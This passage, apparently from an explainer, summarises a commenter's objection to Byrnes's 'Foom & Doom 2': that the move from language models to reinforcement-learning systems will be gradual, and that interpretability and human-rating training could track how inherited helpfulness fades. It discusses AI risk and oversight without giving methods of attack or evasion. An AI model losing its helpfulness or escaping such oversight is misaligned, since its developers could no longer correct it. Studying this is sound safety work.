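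In the comments on *Foom & Doom 2*, a researcher whose views Byrnes had summarised made a more practical objection. He agreed that language models and systems built mainly on reinforcement learning could differ greatly in safety. But he expected developers to move from one to the other gradually, using language models as components. He also thought many current safety methods would still work, including *interpretability* (the study of what happens inside a model) and training on human ratings. If he is right, developers could measure how quickly inherited helpfulness fades and change the training before it is gone.
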